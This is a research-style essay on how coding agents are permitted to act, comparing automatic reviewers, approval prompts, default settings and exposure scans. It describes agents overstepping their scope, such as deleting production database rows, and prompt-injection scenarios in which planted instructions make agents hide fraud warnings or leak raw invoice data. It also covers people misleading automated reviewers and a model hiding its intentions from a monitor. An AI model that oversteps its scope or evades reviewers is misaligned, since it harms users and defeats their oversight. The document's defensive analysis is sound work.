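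*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

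In a separate test, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3 percent of synthetic overreaching actions. This doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's reviewer, because Anthropic's was tested on 52 cases from real work.

OpenAI is stricter with its own staff in one respect. Its *Running Codex safely* describes a configuration that turns on the automatic reviewer but also requires the sandbox, so employees cannot choose full access. A network policy allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

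Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, sets its defaults by type of action. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, the agent can read and edit most files in the workspace without asking, but it needs approval to change configuration files or run terminal commands. Users must also approve each connection to an outside tool and each call to that tool. They can loosen these requirements with a list of trusted commands or an automatic reviewer, which Cursor describes as best-effort guardrails, not a hard security boundary.

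Cursor's rule for edits assumes that the user can reverse them through version control. But the company warns that if a developer's software reloads automatically whenever a file changes, an edit may run before anyone has looked at it. Restoring the file would not undo whatever the program had already done.

Official advice is similar but keeps people more closely involved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise widening an agent's access in stages, with continuous evaluation to decide when to start each stage and when to withdraw access after failures. They want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and connections out of the network. Auto mode, by contrast, normally lets the agent make read-only web requests without asking anyone. Requiring approval for every such request would bring back constant prompts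 for people using coding agents, so the agencies' list suits a factory's control system better than a developer's laptop.

### Who decides what is high risk

The maker writes the first list of high-risk actions and can change it without the customer doing anything. In March 2026, auto mode's default rules blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the version a team treats as official. Anthropic now allows this by default in the repository where the agent is working. The newer rule removes a nuisance for a small project, but a push can have much larger consequences at companies that automatically release whatever reaches the main branch to their customers. The reviewer still checks the content of a push, and an administrator can add a rule that requires a person's approval, but only if they know about the change.

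The list has also grown from just over 20 blocking rules to more than 40. Some of the newer rules are very specific, such as one against deleting files from a shared temporary folder based on their age. This suggests that Anthropic is learning from experience, but also that nobody could have written the full list at the start.

Customers set their own limits on what an agent can do without review. Vorwerck reports that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. At the payroll company Gusto, Chad Kunsman checks every action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic selected these success stories, but they show experienced users adding limits based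 on things a maker cannot know, such as which mistakes would embarrass them in front of a colleague.

Scoring actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up across several of them. Sorting mail is usually harmless, but an injected instruction could make the office agent file the bank's fraud warnings in a folder nobody opens. Somebody could easily reverse each move, but only if they noticed it.

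### Trust that an attacker can use

An agent's record comes from ordinary use, so it is weak evidence of how the agent will behave under attack. The 3/n calculation holds only if future cases resemble past ones, and an attacker looks for a case that doesn't. A patient attacker could even send the office agent months of harmless supplier emails before sending a malicious one.

In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents have also come to trust the procurement agent's actions without checking them, so the attacker gains that trust along with the agent's permissions. In another of their scenarios, an agent that handles customer support tickets uses an outside scheduling component, and the organisation checks the component's access only once, at start-up. When an attacker later compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the old authorisation, and the attacker moves on to the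 agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies recommend checking authorisation again at every request and lowering an agent's trust score when it behaves abnormally. Repeated checks are the stronger measure, because an attacker who imitates the agent's normal work may never cause an anomaly. Trust should also lapse when the agent changes, because a good record with one model and three tools is weak evidence of how a newer model with ten tools will behave.

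Claude Code keeps most permissions short-lived. If a user tells the agent that a blocked action is allowed, the approval normally covers only the action the user named. Limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", can also be lost. The reviewer finds them by rereading the conversation, and compaction can drop the message, as it did with the instruction to Yue's OpenClaw agent. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which ordinary code enforces in every mode.

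### A model judging a model

The main argument for a separate reviewer is that it has a different job from the main agent. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training pushes the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. A separate decision is also easier to test. Anthropic's engineers could measure error rates because they could run the reviewer alone on thousands of recorded actions.

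However, the reviewer is still a language model, with the weaknesses that led others to put protection in ordinary code. It misses 17 percent of overreaching actions, and Willison considers even a 99 percent catch rate for attacks a failing grade. His standard is for attackers who keep trying, whereas Anthropic tuned its reviewer mainly for agents that do too much while trying to help. Such an agent isn't looking for actions the reviewer will miss, so catching five in six of its oversteps prevents a good deal of harm. That catch rate is less reassuring if the agent is working against its user.

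Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that people and automated tests both found ways to mislead their reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on the reviewer to catch a model that is strategically hiding its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check.

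A reviewer is therefore easiest to justify as a second layer, inside limits that don't depend on its judgement. Codex works this way by default when a user turns on its reviewer. Claude Code users can get something similar by combining auto mode with the sandbox and a few rules that always block certain actions, such as the ban on recursive deletion that Nuro's engineers use.

Companies also have to decide who is responsible for the reviewer's mistakes. In InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode*, Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, observes that the AI is now the approver as well as the actor, while "Most governance docs still name a human there". At a company with such a document, an employee may be formally responsible for thousands of approvals they never saw.

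## Whether default settings decide what people run

The case for shipping systems locked rests on most customers keeping the settings they receive. The maker's choice then protects people who never think about security. But if customers loosen everything in the first week, a locked product ends up about as exposed as an open one and has also annoyed its users. Good evidence exists for both patterns, and which one occurs seems to depend largely on how often a setting gets in someone's way.

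### Defaults that people kept

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), the best-known study of defaults, examined a large US company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a pension plan that workers pay into from their wages. Until April 1998 employees had to sign up. After that the company enrolled new staff automatically, at 3 percent of pay in a low-risk fund, and anyone could leave or change the terms. About 86 percent of the automatically enrolled employees took part, compared with 49 percent of those hired in the year before, who had been at the company longer. More than half of the automatically enrolled participants kept both the 3 percent rate and the fund, a combination that almost nobody had chosen when employees had to sign up themselves.

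Employees didn't choose which rule they joined under, so the difference is unlikely to come from one group being more careful than the other. That makes the study better evidence of cause and effect than most research on software settings. It also gives makers a reason to choose defaults carefully, because people keep bad ones too. Some employees would have saved more than the default 3 percent if they had been forced to decide.

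A pension contribution, however, does not interrupt an employee's day once it is set up. An agent's approval prompt can appear dozens of times a day, often next to a button that turns it off. The pension study is therefore a good guide to settings that users rarely notice, such as whether an agent keeps a log, but a poor guide to settings that interrupt their work.

In 2018 a Google engineer said that fewer than one in ten active Google accounts used two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. Google later turned it on automatically for more than 150 million people, most of whom had not sought it, and reported in February 2022 that break-ins among them had fallen by half. Something else may explain part of the fall, because Google chose accounts that already had a backup way to sign in and published no comparison with similar accounts that it had not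 enrolled.

Microsoft's equivalent for organisations, called security defaults, has been on for new customers since October 2019. In May 2022 Microsoft reported that most organisations left it on, and that those using it suffered 80 percent less compromise than its customers overall. This comparison is weaker evidence than Google's, because organisations that switched the protection off, or had signed up too early to get it automatically, may have differed in other ways.

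Attackers also respond to defaults. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros (small programs inside Office documents) by default in files from the internet. The security firm Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns using certain other file types rose by nearly 175 percent. Because attackers shifted to other file types, the fall in macro attacks overstates how much safer people became.

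Amazon's S3 storage shows that a safe default can fail for years. Files were always private by default, yet companies regularly exposed customer records by opening their storage to the public. Since April 2023, every new storage area has had a block that customers must remove before they can make its contents public. Comparing areas created just before and just after the change would show how much the extra step helped, but Amazon's announcement included no such comparison.

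### Systems that answer strangers

Outsiders cannot see most of the settings people choose, but they can count the systems that respond to anyone over the internet. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a project with the scanning company Censys, covers Ollama, free software for running language models locally. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* covers OpenClaw. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) and Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* are scans of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach outside tools.

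| Scan | Count | Method | Setting as delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama (SentinelOne) | 175,108 hosts in 130 countries | Repeated scans over 293 days | Accepts connections only from its own machine |
| OpenClaw (Censys) | 21,639 on 31 January 2026 | Search for the title of the control page | Accepts connections only from its own machine |
| MCP (Zhou and colleagues) | 7,973 live servers, 3,233 of them without authentication | Two search engines for internet devices, then a test connection to each candidate | The protocol's first version required no authentication |
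| MCP (Censys) | 12,520 on 28 April 2026; over 21,000 by 6 May | A probe that lists each server's tools but never runs them | The protocol does not enforce authentication |

The 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts are evidence against the idea that people keep default settings, because somebody had to change a setting before the software would accept connections from the internet. That takes only one change, and nearly half of the hosts advertised that their models could call tools. But a scan counts only the people who opened the software up. If ten million people ran Ollama, 175,108 would be fewer than 2 percent of them, and almost everyone would have kept the closed default. Nobody knows the real total. Many of the exposures were also brief, since 36 percent of the hosts appeared in only one observation.

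Counts of OpenClaw instances vary widely. SecurityScorecard counted 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. longform.social contrasts SecurityScorecard's later figure of 135,000, from February, with Censys's 63,070 on 31 March, and explains that the two figures measure different things at different times. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March. An exposed instance does not necessarily accept commands from strangers. Most of those in Censys's January scan still required a token, a kind of password.

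The sources disagree about what the default was. Techzine reports SecurityScorecard's finding that OpenClaw automatically listened on every network connection, including the public internet, whereas Censys describes the default as local. They may both be right about different installations. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the default is local-only except inside a container, a packaged environment that cloud servers often use. In a container, OpenClaw listens on all connections, but it will not start that way unless authentication is set up.

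*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, an analysis of 17,470 instances, found 98.6 percent of them on cloud and hosting networks and concluded that most were deliberate server installations. At least 30 percent of the instances in Censys's scan appeared to run on Alibaba Cloud, one of the companies that offered one-click installation of OpenClaw, although Censys warns that its view of the internet may inflate that share. One-click users get the hosting company's settings, whatever OpenClaw's developers chose. Even if a developer ships secure defaults, most exposed copies can still come from a reseller that weakened them.

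MCP comes closer to a test of an open default. The protocol required no authentication when Anthropic released it in November 2024. Later versions describe a standard sign-in method, but a server can still run without one. In Zhou and colleagues' scan, 40.55 percent of live servers had no authentication, so about six in ten operators had added some. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which gave anyone who connected more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The 40.55 percent therefore includes both demonstrations, which it may be sensible to leave open, and mistakes like that database.

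Some counts of open tool servers also measure only whether strangers can see the tools, not whether they can run them. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg reports that all 119 servers his team checked by hand listed their tools to anyone. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* points out that a well-built server can list its tools openly and still refuse to run them for strangers.

Reading the code gives a much lower figure. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the published code of 14,353 MCP servers and flagged 9.57 percent for unauthenticated network exposure. A manual check found about 71 percent of such flags correct, which lowers the estimate to roughly 7 percent. The two studies are compatible because much of the code in a public registry may never run on a public address, whereas Zhou and colleagues looked only for servers that were already reachable.

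### The dispute over Ray

Ray is free software that spreads AI work across many computers. Part of it accepts programs over the network and runs them without checking who sent them. In 2023 security researchers reported this to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, as one of several vulnerabilities. Anyscale fixed the others but disputed this one. It argued that Ray is meant to run programs on request, and that it instructs operators in the documentation to keep Ray inside a controlled network.

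In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting the missing check since at least September 2023 to take over Ray clusters, mine cryptocurrency, and steal passwords and keys. Because Anyscale, the maker of Ray, disputed the flaw, some scanning tools did not report it, so operators who looked for known vulnerabilities could miss it. Anyscale responded to the attacks with a tool that checks whether a cluster is reachable from outside. In November 2025 Oligo described a new wave of attacks and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand.

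Anyscale's position is reasonable for a company with a competent network team, which gains little from a password on a machine that outsiders cannot reach. But many people who ran Ray were evidently not in that situation, and the documentation did not protect them. The case is weaker evidence about whether operators would have kept a safer default, because for most of that time Ray had no authentication setting to turn on, and operators had to build the protection themselves. Ray 2.52 added token authentication in late 2025, but left it off by default.

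### Four agents tested largely as delivered

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents with the settings recommended to users. They tried 16 attacks on each of four agents, OpenClaw and three similar ones. The attacker was either someone allowed to message the agent or the author of an add-on. Each attempt started from a clean copy of the virtual machine, and a monitor in the operating system recorded whether the harmful action actually happened. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

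| Agent | Design | Succeeded | Blocked | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, with the sandbox off by default | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restrictive container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | A rewrite with security as its main aim | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | A deliberately small program, tested with its sandbox on | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, the attacker asked the agent for a secret that another user had told it. In the other, the attacker had the agent message someone who had never contacted it. The first test is a little unfair to OpenClaw, whose developers describe it as an assistant for one trusted person. Other failures did not depend on how many people shared the agent. For instance, OpenClaw's audit tool checks for a command that runs text as code, but misses it if the opening bracket is on the next line.

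The sandbox results are the most informative about defaults. Five attacks targeted protected parts of the host computer or the agent's own files and settings. All five worked on OpenClaw, but only one worked on NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container, so adding the container stopped the other four. The two tests used different chat services, which probably matters little here. None of the attacks worked on Nanobot, but only because the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which the documentation recommends but which is off by default.

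McKerchar notes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that most agent products include some kind of sandbox, but that users often have to switch it on themselves, as in Claude Code. Nothing reminds them that the sandbox is off, so based on the pension study, we would expect people to leave it off.

Pirch and colleagues argue that stricter settings require detailed knowledge that an average user can't be expected to have. This is their judgement, since they did not test a hardened OpenClaw or watch users try to configure one. It is plausible, because even developers who set out to build secure agents made small mistakes that let attackers change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's standing instructions.

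The choice of model mattered too. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When the researchers repeated the OpenClaw attacks with GPT-5.5, without adapting their prompts, only five of the 16 worked, though more persistent attackers would probably have succeeded more often. On IronClaw, six of the seven successful attacks still worked with GPT-5.5. Changing the model can therefore make a user much better or worse protected, even if every security setting stays the same.

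### How people loosen a closed default

Claude Code shows how users can weaken a strict default. Until August 2026, it started most users with approval prompts. According to UpGuard, a security company, when the agent repeatedly performs similar actions, it asks whether to add a rule to a settings file, then runs matching commands without asking. The user makes this decision in the middle of a task, when the benefit is obvious but the danger is easy to miss. To reverse it, the user has to open the file later, for no immediate benefit. This is the one-way loosening that Wang and colleagues described.

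According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created at least one rule allowing shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Sixty-two percent had at some point either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

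The closed default didn't last for a large share of users, though three-quarters of sessions still started with some checks on. A few heavy users could account for many of the unchecked sessions.

Users seem to loosen default settings more as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises AI research, reports Anthropic's finding from February 2026 that automatic approval rises from 20 percent to over 40 percent with experience. The figures fit two explanations. People may learn what the agent does well and stop checking it, or those who dislike handing over control may give up on the product early, so that the users with long experience were always more willing to do so.

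People don't loosen every restriction. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 57 percent were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and almost as many were if safeguards limited risky actions. But 56.1 percent said they would never grant an agent administrator access. People are often stricter in surveys than in practice, but these answers suggest that users would keep a default that protects something they already fear losing longer than one that blocks routine commands.

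Far fewer people tighten their settings, at least in the files they publish. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 published agent configuration files and found declared permission limits in 31 of them, or about half a percent. In the same collection, 33 percent of the files for GitHub Actions, an older tool that automates software tasks, declared such limits. Developers had never revised 58 percent of the agent files after first saving them. The true share is probably higher than half a percent, because the search could have missed some limits and developers may keep others in unpublished personal files.

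Developers may also think they have tightened a setting when they haven't. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, studied 481 public files of plain-language instructions for Claude Code. Only about 4 to 16 percent of the security rules the study identified matched a control built into the product, depending on how exact the match had to be. A developer can replace "never run npm publish" with a rule that blocks the command, but no built-in control can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because something has to judge what counts as a secret. Neither the file nor the agent shows which instruction will hold. Some developers who seem to have simply kept the defaults therefore tried to add protection and had no setting to change.

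Saved permissions can also become outdated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined eight coding agents and found that approvals can carry over from one task or session to the next, after the reason for them has gone. The approved tool may change as well. Kraishan found that 4.2 percent of MCP servers with more than one published version had moved to a different internet host while keeping the same name, and installed clients receive no notice of this. A user who approved such a server before it moved would now be trusting a host they had never approved.

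### A trial that could settle it

These studies can't separate the effect of a setting from the kind of person who chooses it. Someone who turns off every check may be careless, or may be an expert working on a disposable machine with nothing worth stealing. If the careless users suffer more break-ins, their carelessness is part of the cause, and if the experts suffer fewer, the open setting looks safer than it is.

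A maker could assign default settings at random to new customers to test whether they decide what people run. Half would get an agent with its sandbox on and its network access limited, and half would get the product's existing default. Everyone could change every setting. Within each half, the maker would also vary how people loosen a restriction. Some could do it with one click when the agent hits a limit, and others only from a settings page. This comparison would show whether people object to the restriction itself or loosen it just because the product makes that easy.

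The maker would then record who still had the sandbox running after a day, a month and six months. It would also need to measure how the protection affected people's work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways of granting permission by the required actions completed, the overreaching actions blocked, the number of prompts and the total time people spent intervening. A trial of defaults could use the same measures and also count how many customers left for a less restricted product.

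The first analysis should compare the two groups as assigned, including everyone who changed their settings. That gives the effect of the default. The effect of the sandbox itself, on customers who run whatever they are given, is then

(H_open − H_locked) / (S_locked − S_open)

where H is the share of each group that suffers a harmful incident and S is the share that runs the sandbox. Suppose 80 percent of the locked group and 20 percent of the open group run it, and incidents affect 0.7 percent and 1.0 percent. The locked default prevented incidents for 0.3 percent of customers. Dividing by 0.6 gives 0.5 percent, so among customers who follow the default, the sandbox spared about one in 200. This assumes that the default affects harm only through the sandbox, and that nobody switches the sandbox off because it came on, or on because it came off.

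A few hundred customers in each group would be enough to measure whether people keep the setting, but measuring harm takes many more. The maker would need about 4,700 customers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in incidents from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and about 47,000 if incidents were ten times rarer. The large makers have enough users for groups of either size.

Random assignment should be by organisation, because colleagues share settings. Even that would not fully separate the groups. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* found that about a tenth of the agent configuration files it tracked were exact copies of files in other projects, and that three-quarters of the matching pairs spanned two organisations. Some customers in the locked group would therefore copy settings from the open group, making the two defaults look more alike than they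 are. The maker could reduce the problem by recording which settings came from a copied file and which the customer changed by hand.

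## Whether asking a person to approve each action protects anyone

Keeping an agent's strict settings helps a customer only if those settings work. In many agents, the strict setting is an approval prompt, which makes the agent wait for the user's permission before it acts. Makers like this compromise because the agent can still do anything the user allows. But an approval prompt works only if the user reads each request and can tell from it whether the action is safe.

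### What 21 agents rely on

Wang and colleagues compared the 21 products in their review with 59 academic papers, as of April 2026. Sixteen products let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and 14 followed written policies. None labelled data by how far the agent can trust it, as CaMeL does, and none used intent anchoring, which automatically checks each action against the user's original request. Thirteen of the papers proposed one of these two methods, while only five dealt with approval.

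Wang and colleagues claim that no existing method combines low effort for users with strong protection. They rate approval of each action as strong but exhausting, and say it turns users into "OK-button machines". Boundaries take moderate effort but tend to widen over time. Written policies are reliable mainly in formal languages that ordinary users cannot write, and trust labels require people to think about where data came from, which they don't naturally do. Intent anchoring takes no effort, but users can't see it working or tell why it blocked something. These ratings are the group's own judgement, since they ran no user studies. Their high rating for approval also depends on users reading the prompts, which the group doubts users do.

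They still argue that people are necessary, because only the user knows what the user intended. A request to "fix this bug" doesn't settle whether the agent may change the database, and a more capable model can't supply an answer the user never gave. They cite research in which letting agents ask clarifying questions raised success on vaguely specified tasks by up to 74 percent.

Another of their arguments is now out of date. None of the 21 products used intent anchoring, and they took this as a sign that the industry had chosen to rely on human approval. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which does something very similar to intent anchoring by comparing the agent's actions with the user's messages, has since become the default.

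The argument about intention is stronger, but it shows only that a person has to supply the information at some point, not that a prompt before each command is a good way to get it.

### Anthropic's planted commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of people with its automatic reviewer. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

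The testers refused 143 of the planted commands (13.6 percent), while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining figures in the table.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

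Using both checks would therefore have caught only six more commands than the reviewer alone. The testers also did worse on the commands the reviewer missed, refusing about 5 percent of them, compared with 15 percent of those it caught.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Security researchers call this decline approval fatigue. The reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the testers' figures compare different people. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the ones who reached 50 prompts, some of the decline comes from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

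Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower that mode's percentage even if users were no safer.

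### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic designed the trial and sells the product that did better in it. The same announcement also reported that no prompt injection had succeeded against auto mode in an outside firm's test, and Willison responded to that result by asking for more independent confirmation.

Users' 97 percent approval rate, up from the 93 percent Anthropic reported in March, is weak evidence that they approve actions carelessly. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of all actions. The planted commands are much better evidence because users should have rejected every one.

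Those commands may not resemble real ones, though. The testers had no project to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered, which would lower their score. The danger was also plain from the text of the command, which helps a reviewer that relies on text. When an agent oversteps in real work, the action usually has some plausible connection to the task. The March version of the reviewer missed 17 percent of real cases of that kind, compared with 11 percent in this trial.

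Independent findings on how people handle approvals are largely consistent with Anthropic's. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64 percent of 203 developers reported often approving at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was still 61 percent. Knowing of security or privacy problems involving agents didn't seem to help, since the share was 70 percent among developers who knew of such problems and 43 percent among those who did not. This may be because heavier users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

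Field data on a related task show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed people who review code that agents submit to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 30.1 percent of these submissions in their early reviews and 36.8 percent in later ones, and put less effort into their comments. Their approval rate for human-written code fell over the same period, so they had not simply become more lenient. Some of the increase could be justified trust, but the researchers think habit under a growing workload explains the pattern better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who worked with agents often decided whether to check further by whether the result visibly worked. They said a failure could make them start checking again, but a long run of harmless prompts gives them no such reason to.

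Web browsers had the same problem earlier. A 2013 field study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that users clicked through about 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about website certificates, but a third of Firefox's. The warnings were about the same kind of problem, so their design probably explains much of the difference, although the browsers also had different users. Browser makers simplified the wording and showed fewer warnings, and more people heeded them. Wang and colleagues draw on this history to argue for improving prompts instead of removing them.

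Independent tests of automatic reviewers are less favourable than Anthropic's. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three coding agents on 128 tasks, where the requests were often vague about what the agent was allowed to do. One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but it didn't specify whose files. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of its agent's 24 out-of-scope actions (54 percent), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80 percent) and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93 percent). Claude Code's reviewer also blocked 37 percent of the actions that were within scope. The tasks come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier stress test of auto mode in which most out-of-scope actions also got through.

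These tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. No reviewer could have known the rule, but the person who wrote the request might have. Anthropic's trial did not test this advantage, because people can refuse a clearly dangerous command without knowing the user's intentions.

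### What the prompt leaves out

Users can apply what they know only if the prompt shows the relevant facts. A request to cancel a job by its number doesn't reveal whose job it is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

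*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests approval prompts that show more. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file's name looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the raw rows.

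Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
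| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. It is less certain that the final step, from a log to a stated consequence, helped, because with 20 people per version the difference in harmful approvals could be due to chance.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45 percent of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's trial. They had been asked to judge requests, half of which were harmful, so they had reason to be suspicious. In ordinary work harmful requests are rare, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk. Anthropic's lower figure is therefore probably closer to the rate in everyday use, while the 45 percent shows what people can do when they pay attention.

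Automatic reviewers also do better with more information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code, because the command runs whatever instructions the project contains. The paper's tool runs each command in a sandbox first, records what changed, and gives that record to a reviewing model, which keeps or reverses the result. On 682 tasks, harm occurred in 19.7 percent with no approval, 14.8 percent under auto mode and 6.7 percent with the paper's tool. The auto mode test used another company's model as the reviewer, so its result may understate the protection customers get. The tool can't undo an email or a payment, so the sandbox has to block the command's network access during the trial run.

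### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 are harmful. The table shows estimated results if a person must approve every action, and if an automatic reviewer checks them all instead.

| Who reviews, and the source of the error rates | Interruptions | Harmless actions refused | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, from Anthropic's data | 10,000 | At most 299 | 8.6 |
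| A person, from Hossain and colleagues' short prompt | 10,000 | About 830 | 5.5 |
| Automatic reviewer, from Anthropic's data | 0 to 49 | 40 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Automatic reviewer, from Yang and colleagues' test of Claude Code | 0 to about 3,650 | About 3,650 | 5.4 |

The first row assumes that users reject 3 percent of prompts and catch 13.6 percent of harmful actions. Some of the 299 refusals would not be mistakes, because users also reject harmless actions they don't want. The third row uses auto mode's March rate of wrongful blocks, 0.4 percent, and a miss rate between 11 and 17 percent. The range for interruptions is wide because not every block leads to a question for the user. The table assumes that one action in a thousand is harmful, an invented rate, and that harmful actions are as easy to spot as those in the relevant test.

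Automatic review does better than a person approving each action on every measure in Anthropic's figures, but in Yang and colleagues' figures it lets through about as many harmful actions as an attentive person and refuses far more harmless ones. Results in ordinary work presumably fall somewhere between these, depending on how clearly users state what they want.

Reading carefully also takes time. At 16.3 seconds each, 10,000 decisions would take about 45 hours. With the prompt that states consequences, they would take 92 hours, and 2.4 harmful actions would get through instead of 5.5. That is about 15 extra hours of reading for each additional harmful action stopped. By Herley's reasoning, the extra time is worthwhile for a production database but not for a folder of drafts.

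A person could instead be asked to approve only the actions that the automatic reviewer blocks. On Anthropic's figures, that would be about 49 requests, nine of them harmful, so the prompts would be rare and worth reading. But the person would need to be able to overrule the reviewer, and would sometimes do so wrongly. If they approved 55 percent of the harmful requests, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the short prompt, about five of the nine harmful actions would go ahead.

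### Asking before the work starts

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it begins. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual actions. This suggests that people engage more when the agent asks once, about the whole task, in terms they understand. Many probably reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the higher rate isn't evidence that they are good at spotting danger. Planting a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with commands, would test whether they notice it.

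Approving a plan also protects the user only if the agent has to stick to it. CaMeL enforces the plan with ordinary code, but an agent that can revise its plan freely may still follow an instruction it reads halfway through the task.

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence for asking early. They added a statement of scope to each request, such as one that let the agent delete only files in the development area that belonged to a particular person and project. When the three reviewers checked the same recorded actions again with these statements, their miss rates fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and they blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the statements, they took no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

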